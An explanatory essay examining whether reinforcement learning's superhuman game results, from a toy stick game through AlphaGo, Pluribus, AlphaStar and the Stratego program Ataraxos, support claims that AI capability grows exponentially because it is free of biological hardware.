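# Reinforcement learning's superhuman results and the case for exponential AI progress

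## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. In the 2010s researchers combined this older idea with large neural networks (mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers), and the resulting programs began to beat strong human players at games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of such work at the AI company DeepMind, Silver (2016) reported that one program design reached human-level scores in almost half of 50 Atari video games and that another beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match.

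Results like these support the claim that RL systems outperform humans at particular tasks. Call it the performance claim. The word "particular" matters: on Silver's chart of the Atari results, where 100% stands for the human score, the same design reached 2,539% at Video Pinball and 0% at Montezuma's Revenge. (Later versions reached human level in almost all of the games.)

A bolder claim, called the growth claim here, often accompanies it. This is the claim that AI capability can grow exponentially because AI does not depend on biological hardware. Its supporters reason that engineers can enlarge, speed up and copy a program, which nobody can do with a brain. David Silver's view falls between the two claims. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that RL was the only route to AI that could surpass human knowledge, which goes beyond particular tasks but does not include a rate of growth.

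The performance claim could be true even if the growth claim is false. A win over a human shows only that the program outperformed that person at that task on that date. It doesn't show how fast the program was improving when it passed the human mark, or whether it kept improving afterwards. Pocket calculators have beaten everyone at long division for half a century, but this isn't evidence that they are getting exponentially better at it. Exponential growth can also occur without superhuman performance. A robot that doubled its running speed every year would still be slower than a person for a while if it started slowly enough.

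### One small game

In one game, two players start with four sticks and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last stick wins. An RL program can learn this game using only a short table of numbers.

- The **state** is the number of sticks left when the program has to move.
- The **action** is taking one stick or two.
- The **reward** is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it arrives only at the end of the game.
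- The **policy** is the rule for choosing an action. Here it is a probability for each action in each state, and every probability starts at 50%.
- The **value estimate** is the program's current guess, for each state, of its chance of winning from there. These also start at 0.5.

After a win, the training rule moves the probability of every action the program chose a tenth of the way towards 1. After a loss, it moves them a tenth of the way towards 0. The value $V$ of each state the program passed through moves a tenth of the way towards the reward $r$:

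$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(r - V)$$

In the first game the program happens to take two sticks. Two remain, the opponent takes both, and the program loses. The probability of taking two sticks from four drops from 50% to 45%, and the value of the four-stick state drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

In the second game the program takes one stick, leaving three. The opponent also takes one, and the program takes the last two and wins. The probability of taking one stick from four rises from 55% to 59.5%, the probability of taking two from two rises from 50% to 55%, and the value of the four-stick state recovers to 0.505. Nobody has told the program that leaving three sticks lets it win whatever the opponent does; its preference for that move builds up from the results of its games.

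It builds up noisily, though. Suppose that in the third game the program again takes one stick and again finds two in front of it, but blunders by taking only one. It loses, and the rule lowers the probability of both moves, although the opening was right. Such errors average out only over many games. A good value estimate shortens the process. Once the program has learned that having two sticks on its own turn almost always means a win, it can attribute a loss from there to its last move. A learner's sample efficiency is how little practice it needs to reach a given level, and RL programs that start from nothing tend to need a lot of practice.

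The program can play against a copy of itself, which is called self-play, so its opponent improves as it does. It can also use search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before it moves. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the same basic rule in Go. After each game of self-play, training made the policy more or less likely to play the same way again, depending on the result. Go offers around 250 choices at each of about 150 moves, which creates far too many positions for a table, so a neural network replaces the table and produces probabilities even for positions it has never seen.

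The stick game also has a ceiling. A program that moves first wins every time if it takes one of the four sticks and then, on its next turn, takes all that are left. More training cannot improve on that. Larger games have ceilings too, and Dean notes that computers have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers exactly. In such games the performance claim is true, but the quality of play cannot grow exponentially.

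### From simulators to language models

The stick program gets all its experience from a simulator, software that applies the rules and returns the next state. Go suits simulation because, according to Dean, its rules are exact and deterministic and there is only one reward, at the end. A simulator can supply as many games as the computers have time to play.

Much current RL instead starts with a language model already pretrained to predict text, most of it written by people. The same terms apply. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program called a verifier issues a reward when the answer is complete. *RAPID* (2025) treats the problem more coarsely, as a single step in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Both descriptions have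 the blame problem from the third stick game on a larger scale, because one reward at the end has to cover what may be thousands of tokens.

In mathematics and programming, a symbolic checker or a set of software tests can determine the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, according to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). This is called RL with verifiable rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this method can substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Many other tasks have no exact check. An answer to a request for advice may meet some of the requirements and miss others, and *Soft-SVeRL* treats a right-or-wrong reward as too coarse for such cases.

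Language models also lack the opponent that self-play provides. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, points out that no outside world responds to the model's actions and that the state changes only because the text gets longer. That is true of a model answering an exam question, but a model that runs code and reads the output does get responses from outside. A fixed list of problems also doesn't get harder as the model improves, the way a self-play opponent does. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn the same 0, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of RL can improve it, and that initial competence comes mostly from pretraining.

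For the performance claim, this makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to RL. A stick program that began at 50–50 becomes unbeatable through trial and error, but when a language model with RL training outperforms mathematicians, the result comes from a combination of the human writing it learned from, the RL, and the inference compute (the calculations it does while working on the task).

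### What "superhuman" can mean

People use the word for at least four different achievements.

The weakest is beating an average player, which depends heavily on who is counted in the average. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes rating AI performance in percentiles of adults who have the skill in question, so a writing program is compared only with literate people. Its "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile. The choice of task matters just as much. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim usually picks the tasks.

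Beating a champion is much harder, but a match is a small sample. In a five-game match without draws, a program exactly as good as the champion would have a 6/32 chance, or about 19%, of winning at least four games. The champion may also be having a bad week, or may never have seen the program play. Morris and colleagues rate both AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as "Exceptional", the 99th percentile and one level below "Superhuman". Usage varies even within DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper, calls AlphaGo superhuman in its domain, although Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

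Another possible claim is that a program reliably beats all humans. Morris and colleagues define their top level as "outperforms 100% of humans" and place AlphaZero (AlphaGo's successor for several board games) and the chess program Stockfish there. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a game-theoretic version for a general-purpose AI, under which it must outperform the human player in at least one game, no human may outperform it in any, and expert judges must not find its strategy below average. According to the same paper, however, "superhuman" has no clear meaning in some games where one side's gain is not the other's loss. A claim about all humans includes people who study the program for months looking for weaknesses, so one of them with a repeatable winning method is enough to refute it.

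By contrast, a single success is enough to show that a system can solve a problem no human has solved. The comparison is with everyone who has tried the problem, rather than with an opponent. Genewein and colleagues list examples from AI systems in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem). One such success doesn't show that a system is reliable, since it may have failed at fifty similar problems. It also matters how hard people had tried, because some problems remain unsolved for lack of interest.

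On a workable definition, a system is superhuman if it does better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions, such as the time allowed and the opponents' chance to prepare. It can meet this definition on a single task. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, and they explicitly exclude AlphaGo. They compare the system with an organisation rather than a person, namely tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

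### Exponential in what?

In mathematics, "exponential" names one of several shapes of growth, though in everyday speech it means "fast". The shape determines how the quantity grows later. In the table, $y$ is the quantity that grows, $x is whatever it grows with (time, money, computing power), and the other letters are positive constants.

| Shape | Formula | What happens as $x$ rises |
|---|---|---|
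| Linear | $y = a + bx$ | Each extra unit of $x$ adds the same amount to $y$ |
| Logarithmic | $y = a + b\log_{10} x$ | Each tenfold increase in $x$ adds the same amount, so gains get steadily more expensive |
| Power law | $y = ax^k$ | Each doubling of $x$ multiplies $y$ by $2^k$; the curve flattens if $k<1$ and steepens if $k>1$ |
| S-shaped (logistic) | $y = \dfrac{L}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$ | Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest at $x_0$, then levels off below the ceiling $L$ |
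| Exponential | $y = ae^{kx}$ | Each extra unit of $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor |
| Faster than exponential (hyperbolic) | $y = \dfrac{a}{T-x}$ | Doublings come closer and closer together, and $y$ becomes infinite at $x=T$ |

S-curves and hyperbolic growth are both easy to confuse with a plain exponential. On an S-curve the proportional growth rate is $k(1-y/L)$, so a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its initial rate. Noisy data would hide the difference, so a good exponential fit to past data is little help in locating the ceiling. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the quantity, as it might if better AI sped up the research that produces better AI. If the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. No physical quantity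 does this for long. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to pull the growth rate down well before the quantity becomes infinite, which bends the curve into an S.

The larger problem is that a sentence like "AI is growing exponentially" doesn't specify what is growing or what it is measured against. Genewein and colleagues combine better chips, higher spending on chips and more efficient algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, and estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each year adds the same amount of capability, so capability grows linearly in time. If capability instead follows a power law with exponent $k = 0.1$, each year multiplies it by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26, so it grows exponentially, though far more slowly than compute. Genewein and colleagues also say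 that exponential growth in effective compute could produce either result, or anything in between.

The vertical axis needs a unit too, and the choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. Chess players use the Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points a year for three years. Its rating grows linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially (1 to 1, then 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1), and its expected score levels off towards 100% (50%, then 91%, 99% and 99.9%). So anyone who makes the growth claim has to say which measure of capability should grow exponentially, and why that measure rather than another tracks what people care about.

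### Two readings of "hardware-free"

According to the growth claim, the growth happens because AI is free of biological hardware or, in the stronger versions, of any hardware. AI is free of hardware in the sense that a program is not bound to one machine. Genewein and colleagues call this property substrate independence, meaning that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, and that engineers can pause it, move it, or copy it along with everything in its memory. They cannot move or copy a person's skills out of the brain in this way.

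On the other reading, the claim is false, because it says that a program needs no hardware or that hardware sets no limit on it. Every calculation happens in a physical device, takes time and uses energy. Copying a model's file a thousand times is easy, but running a thousand copies at full speed takes roughly a thousand times the computing power. The words "sufficiently powerful" matter a good deal here, because the advantages over brains that Genewein and colleagues list increase with more or faster computers. The same paper lists physical limits that apply to any AI, however intelligent: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the real time taken by experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, such as those on living organisms.

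Portability alone does not produce improvement either. The finished stick program, moved from a laptop to a supercomputer, will choose its moves faster but win exactly as often.

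## The argument that AI escapes the limits of the brain

People who expect fast growth from AI's freedom from biology usually have more than portability in mind. The best-known list of reasons is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave ten advantages that a digital mind could have over a biological one. Five concern hardware and five concern software. (AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.)

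### Faster parts and editable minds

Most of the hardware advantages come with numbers.

| | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic element | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz) | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz) |
| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second over optical links |
| Number of elements | Somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons | Enough to fill a warehouse or more |
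| Working memory | Four or five chunks of information | Much larger, though hard to compare directly |
| Long-term memory | About a billion bits, on one estimate | Roughly a hundred times that in a cheap smartphone of 2014 |

Bostrom's remaining hardware point is reliability: brains tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades, and processors don't.

The gap in the top row is a factor of ten million. Because neurons are so slow, Bostrom argued, anything the brain does in under a second can involve only a hundred or so steps in a row, so the brain has to do a great many things side by side. Signal speed limits how large a brain can be while still working as one unit. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second it covers 60 centimetres in half that time, and a sphere 60 centimetres across has a volume of about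 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at $6.1 \times 10^{17}$ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. (A human brain takes up less than two litres, so this particular limit is probably not what keeps it small. The skull and the body's energy supply matter more.)

There are no such figures for the software advantages. Experimenters can change a program more easily than living tissue. They can copy it as often as the hardware allows, and the copies can all have the same goal, unlike the members of any large human group. Copies can also exchange memories. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies synchronise their databases so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. This works only between digital minds that use a common format. Finally, engineers could add specialised modules. Seeing feels easy to people because the brain has dedicated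 machinery for it, and a program with equally good machinery for engineering or business strategy might do those as easily.

The table compares individual components, but a comparison of totals is more favorable to the brain. If 100 billion neurons all fired at their peak rate, the brain would produce 20 trillion spikes a second, ten thousand times the number of cycles in a 2 GHz processor. Bostrom accepted that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, but he stressed how much hardware could still improve.

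Some of the brain's limits may be useful. Genewein and colleagues report N. Lawrence's argument that people have to form compact, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never learn to form them, although training on human text seems to supply at least some of the same abstractions.

### Why a fast switch is not a fast thought

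Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, had discussed many of these points two years earlier, under the headings of hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human reasoning. Sotala pointed out that even small differences in speed add up, since a mind running 10% faster than a person would gain more than a month of thinking time every year.

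AI progress also depends on better algorithms, though. On one production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. People had to find those algorithms, because a program doesn't acquire them by moving to a new computer.

Sotala also explained why more processing power may not mean proportionally faster thought. Computers have increasingly gained power from extra processors working side by side, but only some work divides up that way. If a fraction $f$ of a job can run in parallel, Amdahl's law gives the speedup from $n$ processors:

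$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 90% of a job can be split among processors, a thousand processors finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million finish it about 10 times as fast, because the other 10% takes just as long as before. Extra processors can still be useful, because they make it possible to solve a larger problem in the same time. A digital mind might use them to consider more things at once.

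Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, give a much larger figure for speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Their estimate concerns steps that have to happen one after another, so Amdahl's law doesn't reduce it. It goes like this:

- A transistor can switch about $10^9$ times a second.
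- A fast biological neuron fires about $10^2$ times a second (half of Bostrom's figure).
- A transistor can therefore switch $10^9 / 10^2 = 10^7$ times in the interval between two spikes.
- If the work of one spike takes $10^3$ switches in a row, the machine is still $10^7 / 10^3 = 10^4$ times as fast.

At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thinking would take 53 minutes.

The weak point of this estimate is its allowance of a thousand switches per spike. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that generous, because it lets the strength of a spike change a thousand times along its path, with each change depending on the one before. But it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires at all, and they note that scientists don't agree on how many transistors this would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. If they are wrong and a spike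 takes a million, the advantage shrinks from 10,000 to 10. They offer the figure as a point about what physics permits, and nobody has designed such a machine.

Language models work differently from that imagined machine. A single multiplication requires many transistors to switch, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Much of this work can happen in parallel, but the layers have to run in order, and the chips spend a lot of time fetching the model's weights from memory. The model also has to finish each token before it can start the next, because every new token becomes part of the input.

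Suppose that a model writes 100 tokens a second on 2 GHz chips. Each token then takes 20 million clock cycles. A hundred tokens come to about 75 English words, and people speak two or three words a second, so the model produces language around thirty times as fast as a speaker. That is a long way from ten million. (It may also flatter the model, since people presumably think faster than they talk.)

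Models can read much faster than they write because the whole text is available from the start, which lets them process many tokens at once. Genewein and colleagues note that current models take in several books in seconds. The same model can therefore be thousands of times faster than a person at reading but only tens of times faster at writing, so no single ratio describes how fast AI "thinks". Faster thinking also does not shorten the wait for anything else. If one-fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from infinitely fast thought to a factor of five.

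### Copies that pool what they learn

The argument from copying is better supported than the argument from speed, because AI companies already copy models every day. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton traced the advantage to a basic choice in computer design. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing so that every machine can run the same program in the same way. A model's knowledge is a list of numbers, the strengths of its connections, so it can survive the destruction of any one computer, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal.

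A brain is mortal in the sense that its knowledge dies with it unless someone else has learned to imitate what it does. Hinton describes this kind of education as "a slow and painful process". The brain computes with low-power analogue signals and learns to exploit the quirks of its own tissue, so its connection strengths would be useless in another brain with different quirks. Engineers could build analogue computers that work the same way, which would save energy but have the same drawback.

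Digital copies of a model can share what they learn directly. Suppose two copies both start with a connection strength of 0.50. After training on different data, one copy computes an increase of 0.04 and the other a decrease of 0.02. Both apply the average, an increase of 0.01, so each now reflects all the data despite having seen only half of it. Hinton says this sharing, across thousands of copies and billions of connections, is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract of another talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he puts the advantage in sharing information at a factor of millions.

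The method works only if the copies are essentially identical, because the same connection may do unrelated jobs in two separately trained networks. Records of experience are easier to share, but Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can't always learn to make good decisions from watching what another agent did. The copies also all run on digital hardware, the energy-hungry side of Hinton's trade-off. His contrast is strong evidence that digital systems can collect more knowledge than a person can, but it doesn't establish a growth rate.

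### Learning without human data

Pooling helps only while there is something left to learn from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that human data was running short, because most of the text that could still improve a strong model had already been used in training or soon would be. More fundamentally, human data doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered. An agent that generates its own data by acting and observing the results has neither problem, and its data improves as the agent does.

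The argument's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton wanted to extend this approach beyond mathematics. Their agents would learn over months or years, whereas a chatbot typically starts each conversation afresh. Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. If a human expert rates a proposed treatment in advance, the agent can't learn that a treatment the expert dislikes would have worked better. A reward based on the patient's heart rate or sleep removes that limit. Users would still set the goal. If asked to improve someone's fitness, the system would combine signals such as heart rate and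 steps taken into a reward, and adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results.

In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver also argued that supplying human knowledge leaves open how an AI can learn to solve problems for itself. In 2026 he compared human data to a fossil fuel, and self-learning to a renewable fuel "without limit". The comparison is apt. A solar panel will never use up the sun, but it produces only so much electricity a day. Experience can't run out either, but it can arrive slowly, because every simulated game takes computing time and every real trial runs in real time. An unlimited supply therefore doesn't by itself support the growth claim, which concerns the rate.

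Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems mastered simulators with clear rewards but failed to progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They also point out that a new drug still needs trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Faster simulators would help only where they are accurate enough. In a later Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If so, agents will have to gain much of the experience that matters in real time.

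The other half of Silver and Sutton's case, that systems built on human data can't go beyond human knowledge, has held up less well. The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 began with human text, and some of their proofs were new to everyone. This suggests that a system can start from human data without being limited to the human level. It doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, who were criticizing imitation on its own. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include RL on artificial tasks, have begun to match or overtake pretraining in computing power used.

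Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, is trying a purer version of RL. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes RL with no pretraining and no human data, and a "superlearner" that might rediscover language, science and mathematics and then surpass them. Whatever one thinks of the company's larger ambitions, success would show what RL can do without the human writing that language models start from.

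So far the company has mainly raised money and hired staff. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round ever in Europe. The company confirmed the six hires, three of whom worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It doesn't appear to have published any results yet. The team's record in games makes the attempt worth watching, but the new project has to work without the simulator and score that a game provides.

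### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for exponential growth runs roughly as follows.

1. A brain has fixed limits on its size, speed and lifespan.
2. A program can move to a larger machine.
3. A program with more machine power is more capable.
4. Machine power keeps multiplying.
5. Therefore AI capability grows exponentially.

Physiology limits what an individual brain can do. The limits of a group are harder to establish, because groups can recruit members, write things down and build better tools. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target for this reason.

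Theory also confirms that a program can move to a larger machine, though Amdahl's law shows that it may make poor use of the extra power.

In theory, more computing power can keep increasing capability well past the human level. Genewein and colleagues review the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and achieves the best possible average score across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have described algorithms that approximate it and provably improve with more computing power. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for merely linear gains.

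A program that tries every combination of $n$ on-off switches has to make $2^n$ attempts. Ten times the computing power lets it handle about three more switches, whether it started with 20 or 200. If its computing power grows tenfold every year, it therefore gains only about three switches a year. Clever methods do far better, and Genewein and colleagues attribute breakthroughs in search, even in chess, mainly to better ways of narrowing down the options. Researchers therefore have to measure how much capability a real system gains from added computing power, since no general theorem gives the answer.

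The claim that machine power will keep multiplying is a forecast. The physical limit on that power is very high. Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter could perform at most $10^{40}$ operations a second. A machine that performs $10^{15}$ today and improves by 50% a year would take about 140 years to reach that limit.

The nearer limits are economic. Genewein and colleagues' estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year is the product of three trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, hardware spending 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Only the first trend comes from better machines. If the spending trend continued for ten more years, spending would grow almost 10,000-fold, which no economy could afford from today's starting point, and chips, data and electricity may run short before money does.

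Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The switch-searching program satisfies all four. It can move to larger machines, it handles more switches when it does, and its machines can keep multiplying in power, yet its capability grows only linearly. To get exponential growth, the argument needs a stronger premise, such as a power law linking capability to machine power. Freedom from biology doesn't establish such a premise, but it does give a good reason to doubt that AI must stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau there is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems.

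Some versions of the argument add a loop in which better AI speeds up the building of even better AI, as in the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". Sotala describes digital researchers who design faster computers, run on them, and finish the next design sooner. In Sotala's account, this would continue until it met a physical barrier or a bottleneck such as the time it takes to build the computers.

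## Matches against champions in board, card and strategy games

The theoretical argument doesn't establish how well real programs play. Games are a good test of this because the rules determine who wins and rankings identify the best human players. The best-known programs come from DeepMind, and their training method has influenced many later ones.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

AlphaGo, the program that played Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating recorded games of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started from the rules and random play. AlphaZero (2018) applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

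Each program has one neural network. For a position $s$, the network outputs a probability $P(s,a)$ for every legal move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the game's result, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A tree search chooses better moves than the network could alone.

The search builds up a tree of possible continuations through hundreds of short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

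$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value they found, $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all the moves, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network estimates its value, and that estimate updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

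Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. After 100 simulations, A has 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, B has 30 visits and 0.25, and C has 10 visits and −0.20. With $c = 1$, A scores $0.10 + 0.6 \times 10/61 \approx 0.20$, B scores about 0.35 and C about −0.11, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stayed the same, B would have almost 690 visits after 800 simulations, or 86% of the total, compared with the 30% probability the network gave it.

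Training turns that difference into a lesson:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running a search before every move and choosing according to the visit counts.
2. It stores each position together with the share of visits each move received, $\pi_a$, and the final result $z$, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move (0 for a draw).
3. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the visit shares and its prediction moves towards the result. In symbols, it reduces $(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log P(s,a)$, plus a small penalty on large connection strengths.
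4. It plays more games with the adjusted network.

The search usually plays better than the network alone, so the network can improve by imitating it, and a better network then makes the next search stronger. This also eases the blame problem from the stick game, because AlphaZero's policy has a separate target for each position.

DeepMind reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. The method depends on exact rules and on both players seeing the whole board, because the search has to compute the position that follows each move. In poker, the opponents' cards are hidden, so the search would have no definite position to start from.

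### The matches of 2016 to 2019

| Program and game | Score | What helped the program | What helped its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Go (2016) | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Lee had seen published games only by an older, weaker version | The program did not learn between games |
| AlphaZero, chess (2018) | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the chess program Stockfish | It ran on specialised AI chips | Stockfish had strong hardware and three hours a game |
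| Pluribus, six-player poker (2019) | Won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals | Every hand began with equal stacks of chips | They had 12 days to find weaknesses in its play |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II (2018–19) | 10–1 against two professionals | One map and one race; in its ten wins it saw all visible areas at once | In the eleventh game it had to move a camera, as people do |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 (2019) | 2–0 against OG, the reigning world champions | Only 17 of more than 100 heroes were available | The program reacted with a delay of about a fifth of a second |

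Surprise contributed somewhat to AlphaGo's victory over Lee. In *8 years later*, Lee recalled that he had expected to win easily and had thought the match was a casual experiment. His only win came in the fourth game, after he played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The following year, a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

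Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 10,000 hands, but luck still made the size of its lead uncertain. Even after a statistical correction for luck, the lead was only about two standard errors above zero. The standard error was about 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets in a hand. Pluribus is also only loosely an example of RL. It learned by self-play but had no neural network. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better the other actions would have done and made those actions more likely. The computing power for this cost about $150.

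AlphaStar's 10–1 record needs more qualification than the others. Neither opponent was world champion, and one played a race (one of the game's three factions) he didn't normally use. Critics also objected to the program's view of the map and its bursts of very fast, precise actions. DeepMind then built a version with a camera view and tighter speed limits. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server, but this doesn't show it could beat the best players.

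OpenAI Five lost two exhibition games to professional teams in August 2018, eight months before it beat OG. OpenAI then let the public play it for several days, and it won 7,215 games and lost 42. These games kept the limit on heroes. Full Dota 2 is a considerably larger game because heroes differ so much in their abilities.

Both video-game programs needed many additional training techniques. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) note in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that AlphaStar trained in a league where some programs served only to find weaknesses in others. OpenAI Five used no human examples, but it sometimes practised against its own older versions, and its designers hand-designed rewards for progress during a game. The results of 2025 and 2026 came from simpler methods and much less hardware.

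### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces of Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other side's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above $10^{33}$. In Texas hold'em poker, by comparison, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands. The best earlier methods for handling hidden information require too much computation when there are many more hidden possibilities than that.

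Hidden information also makes self-play unstable. In rock-paper-scissors, a program whose copy favours rock learns to play paper. The copy then favours paper too, so the program learns scissors, and the cycle can repeat forever. Bluffing in Stratego causes the same problem. Advancing a weak piece as a bluff works only if the player often advances strong pieces in the same way, so the value of one choice depends on how often the player makes others.

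Sokota and colleagues damped the cycles in their program, Ataraxos, by adding a penalty that pulls its policy towards random play. They gradually weakened the penalty during training and shrank the training updates at a matching pace. The program stays weak if the penalty fades too slowly, but if it fades too fast, play improves quickly, then stalls and often becomes easy to exploit.

The policy consists of two networks, one that places the 40 pieces and one that chooses moves. Both learn from the results of self-play games, and the move network also predicts who will win.

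A belief network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Every piece's true identity is available in self-play, so the network can be trained to predict identities from what a player would have seen, with its predictions checked against the truth. It predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, so that together they form a plausible army. Sokota and colleagues also randomly disabled parts of the network during training to help it handle human opponents, who play very differently from Ataraxos.

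The search combines these networks:

1. The belief network produces a collection of possible enemy armies.
2. For each candidate move, the move network plays out the next moves for both sides against those armies.
3. The program averages the predicted results.
4. It makes one more training-style update to its policy, for the current decision only, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

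In the match, a search used 1,000 playouts of 40 moves and took about 1.26 seconds on average. The randomness in the last step matters because a bluff doesn't work if it is predictable.

Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85% with draws counted as half. If the sides had been evenly matched and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. The games were not really independent, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge, since Niemeijer could change his approach from one to the next.

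On the whole the conditions favoured Niemeijer. The games took place over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer called this a large handicap for the program. But the time limit of 15 minutes a side plus three seconds a move, which is standard online, probably suited a fast program better than a person. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, a total of $1,300. Attendees at the 2025 world championship later played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

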